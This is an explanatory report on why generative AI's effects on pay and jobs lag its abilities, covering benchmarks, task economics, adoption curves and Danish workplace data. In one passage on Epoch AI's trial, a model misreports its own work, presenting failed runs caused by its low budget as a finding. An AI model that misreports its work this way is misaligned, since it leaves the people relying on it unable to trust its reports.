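# Why AI's economic effects arrive later than its abilities: evidence from translation, illustration, stock images and customer support

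## What counts as arrival and what counts as displacement

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or computer code on request, can often do a kind of paid work some time before the people in that trade lose pay, commissions or jobs. Similarly, American firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable returns did not appear until the late 1990s. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research brief by Neale Mahoney and colleagues, attributes much of that delay to the further spending on software, retraining and reorganisation that the computers required.

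By mid-2026, AI's abilities were already far ahead of its effects on employment. OpenAI tests its models on *GDPval* (2025), a set of office tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, such as writing a price quotation or an investigator's report. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. To score them, according to the research group Epoch AI, a specialist ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human expert. In *Introducing GPT-5.5*, OpenAI reported that its model won or tied 84.9% of these comparisons, and it has released stronger models since. Yet *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide job loss associated with AI in US payroll records running to June 2026, although young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen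 behind.

Both results can be true. A task is only part of a job, and a lot has to happen between a model doing some work well and a person losing that work.

### From a demonstration to a lost commission

The process starts when someone shows that a system can do the work. A company then turns the system into a product that outsiders can use. Capability arrival is the date when that product becomes good enough for some paying buyers. Some of those buyers adopt it, meaning that they use it regularly, and some adopters use it in place of work they would have paid a person to do. Displacement comes only after this substitution, and means a fall in the affected workers' pay, commissions, hours or jobs compared with what they would have had without AI. The lag is the time from capability arrival to the first measurable displacement.

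Demonstrations come earlier than products partly because researchers can simplify the work first. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that each GDPval task comes as one fixed instruction, with all the necessary files and no others. Nobody has to ask the client what she meant or search a folder of half-finished projects. Brand and Burnham expected professionals to spend more of the day delegating and checking as scores became high, but did not take high scores as a sign that whole occupations were ready for automation.

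The Remote Labor Index is closer to real trade because it uses 240 projects that freelancers had sold on the platform Upwork, at an average price of about $600. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale built the index. Human judges decide whether the AI's version of each project is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best had reached 15.8% by July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites a November figure of 41.3% from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

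The agents worked under generous conditions in the July test, with up to 24 hours per project, more than thirty professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The testers capped spending at $150 a project for the leading model. At a 15.8% success rate, a buyer who spent the full cap every time would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, more than the $600 comparison price, and would still have to work out which results were acceptable.

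Then the developer has to release the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, that model went first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying subscribers, but Enterprise users had no access until an administrator switched it on. Developers also hold some abilities back. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable has extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

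A product that anyone can buy may still fall short of what buyers expect. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models some of the work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65% of the standard on average, and the staff would have rejected or revised every piece. One model set a budget so low that 22% of its test runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a finding. But a model could make basic charts acceptably at the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and none met the employee standard. AI can evidently be good enough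 for one task in a job but not for another.

Buyers who could use an adequate product often wait. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* lists privacy, security, legal liability, data availability and internal governance among the obstacles. Lawyers, bankers and doctors face most of these, while software developers and freelance editors face few.

People may also adopt AI without taking work from anyone. If a café owner uses it to make a picture for a poster she would otherwise have left plain, no illustrator has lost a commission. The Brookings researchers cited Anthropic's 2025 usage figures, in which about half of Claude's use as a chatbot was to help people with work they were still doing themselves. Businesses that had connected Claude to their own software were trying to automate the work in 77% of tasks.

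Even where AI replaces paid work, incomes can hold up for a while. A firm may move its staff to other duties, or shrink by not replacing people who leave. Freelancers have less protection, since a client can offer a lower rate on the next job. Lower prices can also bring in new orders, sometimes enough to make up for the lost ones.

### Choosing the two dates

Measuring the delay requires choosing a start and an end, and that choice can matter more than the evidence. In an invented market, writers produce short product descriptions for online shops, and without AI their rates, orders and jobs would all have stayed level.

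| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2019 | A laboratory publishes descriptions by its model, and readers mistake most of them for human work |
| 2020 | A start-up sells the model by subscription; it makes up sizes and colours, and most shops cancel |
| 2021 | A corrected version is good enough for small shops that sell cheap goods |
| 2022 | The average freelance rate falls from $10 to $9 a description |
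| 2023 | Yearly commissions fall from 100,000 to 85,000 |
| 2024 | Agencies stop taking on trainees |
| 2025 | After a year of ordinary departures, agency payrolls are a tenth smaller |

The lag is one year if measured from the first adequate product, in 2021, to the fall in rates, in 2022. It is six years if measured from the laboratory demonstration to the fall in headcount. Both figures are correct. The shorter one was useful to a union official in 2021 who wanted to know how soon her members would feel the product's effects, while an official forecasting employment in 2019 needed the longer one. But if one market's lag is six years by the second measure and another's is one year by the first, the difference doesn't show that the first trade was better protected.

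By the definitions above, the lag in this market is one year, but only if somebody recorded freelance rates, which are often private. If the only figures came from agency payrolls, the first measurable displacement would fall in 2025 and the lag would be four years, even though the same things had happened to the writers.

Start dates are also hard to pin down because ability grows unevenly across a trade. The Remote Labor Index found that agents' success rates did not fall as projects took humans longer. Agents finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A single arrival date for "freelance digital work" would therefore mean very little, so each date has to refer to a specific kind of work and kind of buyer.

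Displacement tends to affect prices, commissions, hiring and headcount at different times. Commissions can stop within weeks, while headcount usually falls only as people leave or managers dismiss them. Company announcements are a poor substitute for these measures. A 2026 Brookings review of the research warned that executives have an incentive to credit AI for decisions they made on other grounds, because blaming AI for layoffs reflects better on them than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic.

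### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Much of the public argument about AI and jobs confuses exposure, adoption and displacement, which measure different points on the chain from AI's abilities to its economic effects. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers estimate it by asking people or language models to rate lists of tasks. Adoption is regular use, whether or not it replaces anyone, and displacement is the loss of work to AI.

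Exposure to AI and current use of it can differ widely. Several clerical and administrative occupations rank high on exposure and low on current use, according to the Brookings review. Adoption is hard to measure even on its own. In US estimates collected by SIEPR, about 20% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey used AI, over 40% of employed people in a household survey used it at work, and over 50% of the clients of Ramp, an expense-management company, were paying for it. These figures do not contradict one another, because they count firms, people and one company's customers, who lean towards technology.

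Displacement is rarer than either. In the Census data, only 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. Between 2022 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose slightly less in the most exposed fifth of occupations (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points). An estimate that AI could do half the tasks in an occupation is therefore not a forecast of when its workers will be displaced.

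### Compared with what

Displacement is a loss relative to what would have happened without AI, so it can occur even while employment grows. Economists call that unobserved alternative the counterfactual. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people and would have grown to 1,100 over three years without AI, but grows to 1,040 instead. Employment has risen by 4%, perhaps without any layoffs, but there are 60 fewer jobs than there would have been. Something similar may be happening to computer programmers in the United States, whose employment is still growing but more slowly than before, as SIEPR notes. That slowdown may also have nothing to do with AI, since interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic.

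Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from a similar group that the technology hasn't affected, a method called difference-in-differences. If the occupation above grew by 4% while a comparable occupation that AI barely affects grew by 10%, from 2,000 people to 2,200, the estimated effect of AI is 4 minus 10, or minus 6 percentage points. That is 60 fewer jobs than expected for every 1,000 at the start. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general boom.

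Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed group and grew by about 10% in the less exposed group, so the more exposed group ended about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). They call the result descriptive and do not claim that AI caused all of it.

Their caution is reasonable, because the method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. The Brookings review lists ways exposed occupations differ from others, including pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work and exposure to tariffs. It also describes a study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet in which job postings in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so something else must have started the decline. The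 method can also overstate job losses if displaced workers move into the comparison group and raise employment there.

### The four markets

Four markets have enough evidence to trace parts of the chain in detail. Translation has the longest record, because machine translation was in everyday use well before ChatGPT. Commissioned illustration is largely one-off freelance work, so a buyer can stop buying without dismissing anybody or ending a contract. Stock images, which are ready-made pictures that many buyers license from a library, face the same image generators as illustration but are sold on quite different terms, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of the technology from the effect of how people buy. Customer support is mostly done by employees, and call centres log each worker's output, so researchers can compare measured gains in output with the number of people on the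 payroll.

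## Why doing most of a job's tasks does not remove the job

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) credits Autor, Levy and Murnane with moving the analysis from occupations to tasks in 2003, when they showed that computers affected routine and non-routine work differently. Counting tasks often lowers the estimated risk of automation. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, while Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks inside them and in many cases found fewer jobs in danger.

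A worker who hands half of her tasks to a machine still has the other half to do. Whether she keeps her job depends largely on how buyers respond when the work gets cheaper and on how long AI remains unable to do the remaining tasks.

### The remaining hours set the limit

Suppose a producer of corporate training videos spends four hours on each video writing the script and editing, and another four filming staff at the client's offices. If AI can write and edit as well as she does, she can finish two videos in an eight-hour day instead of one. She cannot finish more than two, however fast the AI becomes, because each video still needs four hours of filming.

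In general, if AI takes over a share s of the hours in a job, output per worker can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level, which is twice the old output when AI takes half the hours and ten times when it takes 90%. Output reaches that maximum only if AI's part needs no human time. If the producer spends an hour checking each video's script and edit, a video takes her five hours and she makes 1.6 a day.

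Filming and editing are complements because footage is of little use until somebody edits it. Cheaper editing therefore makes filming more valuable. If clients keep paying $800 a video, the producer brings in $200 an hour instead of $100. Weavers went through a similar change in the industrial revolution. Many kept working after power looms arrived, but they spent more of their time fixing mechanical faults and minding several looms at once.

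*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends the argument from quantity to quality. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the term "O-ring" for production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply together, and a worker does each task better the more time she gives it.

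The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the algebra, which can be shown with two tasks. Suppose a video's quality is the product of the quality of each task, and the quality of each task equals the hours the producer spends on it. If she spends four hours writing and editing and four filming, the video's quality is 4 × 4 = 16. If AI does the writing and editing at a quality of only 3 and she spends all eight hours filming, the video's quality is 3 × 8 = 24. The video improves even though AI is worse than she was at writing and editing. The gain disappears when AI's quality falls to 2, half of hers.

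Because of this "focus" effect, labour income can rise when a firm automates part of a job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up tasks as if they were separate, overstate displacement when tasks are complements. But the example assumes that filming gets twice as good when the producer spends twice as long on it, and few kinds of work keep improving at that rate. Once extra hours stop improving the video, she can only use them to make more videos, which the firm then has to sell.

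### What happens when the price falls

Suppose the firm employs 100 producers and sells 100 videos a day. If AI does half the hours of work, the firm needs half as much labour per video. If the price falls in proportion to labour cost, it also halves, and clients order more videos. The size of the increase depends on the demand elasticity, e.

Labour per video is now (1 − s) times its old level, and the number of videos sold is (1 − s)^(−e) times its old level. Multiplying the two gives employment, which becomes (1 − s)^(1 − e) of what it was. For s = 0.5 the results are:

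| Case | Videos sold per day | Producers needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price halves, e = 0.5 | 141 | 71 | −29% |
| Price halves, e = 1 | 200 | 100 | none |
| Price halves, e = 1.5 | 283 | 141 | +41% |
| Price stays the same, any e | 100 | 50 | −50% |

When the elasticity of demand is one, the extra orders create as much work as AI saves. Below one, the firm needs fewer people even though it sells more. The same technology can therefore enlarge one trade and shrink another. This is why Bessen argued in 2018 that AI's effect on employment depends partly on demand, as *The Agentic Economy* notes.

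The formula assumes that labour is the firm's only cost, AI is free, wages stay the same, and competition forces the firm to pass on the whole saving. It also assumes that the elasticity is the same for a halved price as for a small discount. Dropping an assumption can reverse the result. If labour makes up only 60% of the price and other costs stay the same, halving the labour lowers the price by 30%. At an elasticity of 1.5, the firm would then sell 171 videos a day and need 85 producers, which is a 15% fall instead of a 41% rise. Demand would need an elasticity of about 1.9 for the firm to keep all 100 producers.

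The elasticity for one firm may also differ from that for its market. A firm that adopts AI before its rivals can cut its price and take their orders, so its staff may grow while total employment in the trade falls.

### Why the losses can come all at once

If demand is elastic, with e = 1.5, the video firm employs 141 producers when AI does half the hours and 316 when it does 90%, but none once AI can produce the footage as well. Demand would be unlikely to stay that elastic through a 90% price cut, because clients would run out of things to make videos about. Still, employment can grow for years and then collapse without warning when AI takes over the last human task. At e = 0.5 the decline is easier to see coming, because the firm employs only 71 producers at the halfway point and 32 at 90%.

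Jobs with few tasks can be fully automated sooner. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* compares a management consultant, whose work combines at least seven or eight distinct tasks, with a long-haul truck driver, whose work is mostly driving. The consultant scores higher on exposure, but the driver's job may be at greater risk because one reliable self-driving system could do most of it.

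Employers also have much more to gain from spending, say, $10 million to automate a task when it is the only one a person still does, because they can then save the whole wage. A reader commenting on the essay concluded that firms might leave a 20-task job alone until outside suppliers had automated 19 of the tasks, and then remove the job almost overnight.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models how the number of human-filled jobs depends on the number of core tasks in each. In a simple version of the model, AI can do 90% of all core tasks, scattered at random across jobs, and a job needs a person as long as one of its tasks does. Only 10% of single-task jobs then still need someone, compared with 65% of ten-task jobs. When AI can do 99% of tasks, the figures are 1% and about 10%. Most ten-task jobs therefore stop needing a person only as the share of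 tasks AI can do rises from 90% to 99%.

The order of the tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several in a row, called a chain, while a person checks only the last output. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI fetches, analyses and drafts as a chain, she checks only the draft report.

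A made-up example shows why this produces sudden changes. Suppose she needs 20 minutes to check a report, whether AI only drafted it or also did the analysis, and she sends failures back until the result is right. Doing the analysis by hand takes her 15 minutes. If AI succeeds at each step 60% of the time, doing the analysis herself and having AI draft the report takes about 48 minutes on average, including checks, while leaving both steps to AI takes 56, so she keeps doing the analysis. At a 90% success rate, the figures are 37 and 25 minutes, so she leaves the analysis to AI, even though checking an AI analysis on its own would take longer than doing it herself. She switches at a success rate of two-thirds. Below that, better AI saves her some time but does not change who does the analysis.

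Demirer and colleagues found signs of this by combining Anthropic's usage records with ordered lists of work steps, some documented by practitioners and others put in order by a language model. Steps done by AI came in consecutive runs far more often than they would by chance, and AI was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the neighbouring steps. AI did fewer of the exposed steps in workflows where those steps were scattered. This evidence shows how people divide up work with AI, but not that anyone lost a job when these runs got longer.

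### Small errors and long jobs

People check AI's work partly because small error rates add up. If an assignment has twenty steps and AI gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole assignment without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98^20), provided the errors are independent. To reach 95%, it would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. A reviewer who catches half the errors raises the share of error-free assignments from 67% to about 82%.

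*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, measured this kind of consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, sixteen answers in all, the average fell to 85.8%.

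The leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on one try and 92.4% when it had to be right on all sixteen tries. If its errors had been independent, the second score would have been about 70%, but the model tended to fail the same questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

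If AI always miscounts overlapping objects, an employer can give that task to a person and leave the rest to AI. But when errors are occasional and could be anywhere, a person has to check all of its work.

The test exaggerates the problem for ordinary office work, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the sixteen-answer measure when the questions contained only text. People working alone without a calculator or search engine got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the leading models' single-try scores. But firms have had much longer to build reviews and second signatures around human error than around AI error.

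Models are also quickly becoming more consistent. Claude Fable 5.1 passed the sixteen-answer test on 49.7% of the question groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 73.7%.

### Tests on whole pieces of work

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its release and judged it close to expert level on most intellectual tasks done with a computer. But he pointed out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. Tests on larger pieces of work come closer to measuring what an employer would have to replace.

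In Epoch AI's November trial on its own staff's work, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard on average and Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Hong found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. A firm that would have hired a contractor for that task now has an alternative, even though it would not be satisfied with the same work from an employee.

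An 82% score does not mean that 82% of the job is gone. In the October round, Hong and colleagues noted that models might be earning the easier marks, since they did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that required judgement. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, one model produced a chart with too much information, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

Scores fall much further when every requirement has to be met. AA-Briefcase, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks, with the information scattered across emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met at least half the criteria.

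The best AI agent still fails more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, though agents have improved rapidly since the index launched. The original study, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), found that 45.6% of failures involved work below professional quality and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed deliverables.

These results matter more to freelancers than the Epoch scores do to Epoch's staff. A freelancer loses the whole commission if the client accepts AI's version of a project, while an employee whose AI tool completes one project still has the rest of her job. The work that comes before a project, such as finding clients and working out what they want, protects the freelancer, but the index leaves it out because every project comes with a written brief and its files.

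Someone also has to check the results, and for now that task falls to people. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it should have shown was malformed. A client would have had to open the model file to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge and found that it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted about 6%. The agent ranked the AI models in roughly the right order but greatly overrated the newest ones.

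### How long the bottleneck stays human

Some economists apply the same reasoning to the whole economy and call the hard tasks weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but growth stays slow because doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another, and human labour improves slowly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human verification is the final weak link, so even if AI did 99% of the execution, the remaining 1% of oversight would hold back growth.

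A limit on growth does not protect workers much. If people do 1% of the hours, output per worker can rise a hundredfold, and at an elasticity of 0.5 the employment formula gives a 90% fall in jobs, even though people would still do the work that limits growth.

The bottleneck task that still needs people may eventually be automated too, because investors have the most to gain from automating whatever holds back the rest. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) includes this incentive in a model where machines improve with the data generated by their use. When tasks are complements, investment leans towards those with the least data, and in the long run automation covers all of them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes another model, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. These models show that a bottleneck need not be permanent, but not how long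 it will last.

Forecasts for particular tasks give a rough idea of how long automation might take. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho tried AI on several of his own tasks early in 2026, and it failed all of them. He gave it an even chance of moving a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's websites by mid-2028, and of writing a publishable article from supplied data by around the end of that year. These are one person's guesses about his own job, made before AI progress sped up in the following months.

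Even if a job's bottleneck task still needs a person, whoever used to do the whole job may not benefit. In Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), pay follows the most expert task in a job, as long as the market price of expertise holds steady. A producer whose editing work is automated keeps her rate if filming was the harder skill, and earns less if editing was. Gans also finds that bundling tasks can protect a senior job while the junior role that used to do the automated part disappears. Demirer and colleagues expect some firms to hire a single, perhaps less skilled worker to check the output of a long chain of AI-performed tasks. Translators who correct machine output usually earn less per word than they did for translating. In customer support, people may keep the difficult cases, but a company needs few people if it has few such cases.

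A bottleneck can also disappear because buyers stop asking for the work that AI can't do. The video firm needs producers on location only as long as its clients want to see their own staff on screen. If most of them decide that a computer-generated presenter is good enough for a fire-safety video, the filming work is gone, even though AI still can't do it.

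## Why firms adopt quickly and reorganise slowly

A company can buy access to an AI system in an afternoon. Changing how its staff work takes much longer, and until the company does that, the purchase has little effect on how many people it needs. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it in a typical week, but for only an hour and a half on average. Over 90% said AI had made no difference to employment at their firm in the previous three years, and 89% saw no effect on sales per employee.

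In November 2026, economists told Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve, that AI use was "wide but shallow" (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026). The share of firms using AI and how heavily each firm uses it grow at different speeds, and surveys mostly measure the share.

### How fast a tool spreads

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. If a(t) is the share of firms that have adopted by year t, then

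a(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here t0 is the year in which adoption reaches one half, and k sets how steep the curve is. The formula follows from assuming that the yearly increase in adoption equals k × a × (1 − a). Few firms adopt at first because they have few others to learn from, and few adopt at the end because most already have. The increase is largest at the midpoint, where it equals k/4.

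Adoption reaches 10% when exp(−k(t − t0)) equals 9, which happens ln(9)/k, or about 2.2/k, years before the midpoint t0. It reaches 90% the same number of years after the midpoint, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/k years. At k = 0.8 that is about 5.5 years, and about a fifth of all firms adopt in the busiest year.

US Census Bureau data allow a rough estimate of k. Every two weeks the Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers. The share saying yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. A logistic curve through those two points has a k of about 0.5 a year, which means adoption would take just under nine years to go from 10% to 90%. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by around the end of 2028, and 90% by 2033.

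An older version of the question gives a much lower level of adoption but nearly the same speed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. By that measure, adoption rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), which also gives a k of about 0.5. Measured adoption jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about AI used in any business function.

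Both estimates assume that every firm eventually adopts, but nobody can tell that from the early part of the curve. If only half of firms ever did, the 2025 and 2026 figures would give a k of about 0.7, and adoption would be close to that limit by 2030. The series also has another break. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes how an executive order led the Bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question from October 2026. The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change does not seem to have confused many respondents.

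Counting firms gives a bakery with four staff the same weight as a bank, but large firms use AI more often. In Willison's averages of the Census data to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 23% of those with fewer than 20. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function at the turn of the year, and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

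### What sets the speed

The speed of adoption depends at least as much on decisions inside firms as on the technology. In *Too Fast to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) treats this speed, k, as the combined result of what firms spend on connecting AI to their systems, redesigning workflows, meeting legal requirements and training staff. These costs fall as firms gain experience and regulators adapt. Governments can speed up or slow adoption through liability rules, industry standards and the timing of their own purchases. Levy Yeyati uses a k of 0.3 to 0.6, taken from surveys of AI adoption, which means adoption takes between seven and fifteen years to rise from 10% to 90%.

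Price matters less than it did for earlier machines, because a chatbot subscription costs little compared with a salary. The remaining factor is management. Danish data described below show that two firms of the same size in the same trade can choose quite differently. A firm whose managers have no plan for the time AI saves may buy the tool early without reorganising its work.

### Dynamos and computers

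Factory electrification is the standard example of the gap between buying a technology and reorganising around it. Edison opened his first generating station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David noted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

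In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. The first factories to buy electric motors often used them to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but didn't change the building or how the work was done. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines on a single floor in the order of production, and stop one without stopping the rest. This usually required a new building, and an owner whose old building still made money had little reason to replace it quickly.

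Going from 5% to 50% in two decades gives a k of about 0.15. By these figures, AI is spreading among American firms more than three times as fast as motors spread through factories, but the figures measure different things. David measured the share of factory power that came from electricity, while the Census Bureau counts a firm if anyone there used AI once in two weeks. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of office work that AI does, but it would be much lower.

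Computers followed a similar path. The economist Robert Solow wrote in a 1987 book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The returns from computers became measurable about ten years later.

Once firms reorganise, the effects can come quickly. Levy Yeyati gives the example of Henry Ford's Highland Park factory, which moved to the assembly line in 1913 and 1914. Output per worker tripled within eighteen months, and so many workers quit that annual turnover reached 370%. To keep workers, Ford more than doubled wages to $5 a day.

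### The J-curve in one small firm

*The Productivity J-Curve*, a 2021 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers an explanation for the delay. A firm that adopts a technology like electricity or AI also has to train people and redesign procedures. Accountants count the hours this takes as labour but don't count the resulting know-how as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

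Suppose an office of ten people prepares planning applications for builders. Each works 1,600 hours a year, and together they sell $1.6 million of work, or $100 per hour worked. The office then subscribes to an AI system that can draft the applications.

In the first year, the staff spend 2,400 of their 16,000 hours learning the system, rewriting templates and deciding who will check the drafts. They are no faster at client work yet, so sales fall to $1.36 million and output per hour to $85. But the office has built know-how worth $240,000, if one values those hours at what clients would have paid. Adding that to sales brings the total back to $1.6 million.

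In the second year, they spend only 800 hours on training and redesign, and an hour of client work now brings in $110. In the third year, they spend none, and an hour brings in $125.

| | Hours for clients | Hours on training and redesign | Sales | Measured output per hour | Output per hour, counting know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 16,000 | 0 | $1.60m | $100 | $100 |
| Year 1 | 13,600 | 2,400 | $1.36m | $85 | $100 |
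| Year 2 | 15,200 | 800 | $1.67m | $104.50 | $110 |
| Year 3 | 16,000 | 0 | $2.00m | $125 | $120 |

The last row shows the opposite error. By the third year the office is using know-how that cost it $328,000 to build and that goes out of date as the software changes. If the know-how lasts four years, the office uses up $82,000 of it each year, which lowers true output per hour by about $5. Official statistics would understate the gains from AI in the early years and overstate them later.

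The number of people the office needs follows the same path. To keep all its clients in the first year, it would have to hire the equivalent of one and a half extra people. Although the office adopted AI on the first day, eight people could not do the work of the original ten until the third year. If builders don't want more applications, two jobs become unnecessary then, and the owner might wait for two people to leave.

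In July 2026, the Harvard economist Jason Furman told the Chinese journalist 冯 (2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*) that some firms have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet learned to, so their hours rise while their output does not. He said most firms have not really begun to use AI on any scale, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a lot.

A tool that doesn't work would produce the same first-year figures as the office in the example, so low productivity after a purchase is weak evidence for a J-curve unless somebody also observes the training and redesign. Some of the extra work may also be permanent, and the dip won't end if checking the tool's output never gets faster. In a European Central Bank survey from June 2026, 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more work, and those who did not most often blamed the time they spent reviewing its output, according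 to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026).

### Inside Danish workplaces

The most detailed evidence on what happens inside firms comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with the national statistics office to survey workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect early: teachers, journalists, accountants, office clerks, software developers, marketing staff, financial advisers, legal professionals, and HR, IT support and customer support workers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2024, and 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers. They linked these answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

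Denmark is a good place to look for early effects because employers there can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American employers can, and most workers in these occupations negotiate their pay every year. Danish workers had also adopted chatbots about as widely as Americans.

Workers reported that 43% of employers encouraged the use of chatbots, another 21% allowed it and about 6% banned it. Within an occupation, a firm's size, age and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in whether it encouraged their use.

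Chatbot use was more common where employers supported it. Among people whose employers did nothing, 41% had used a chatbot at work at least once and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and provided training, 93% had used one at least once and 28% used one daily. In those workplaces, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

Workers mostly filled the time they saved with other work. Among chatbot users, 85% moved some of it to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. About 17% of users in workplaces with an active employer had taken on tasks that did not exist before, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Of the teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% also reported extra work because of AI, largely from dealing with their pupils' use of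 it.

Humlum and Vestergaard then used difference-in-differences to compare users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but the gap was just as large before the launch. Economists ran into the same problem with office computers in the 1980s, when computer users earned more, but so did people who used pencils. The estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% in either direction. Daily users and people who reported large time savings did no better, and 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

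Chatbot users were, however, more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since the launch, often moving into IT support or office work. The pay of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish workers, but too few people switched to change the average.

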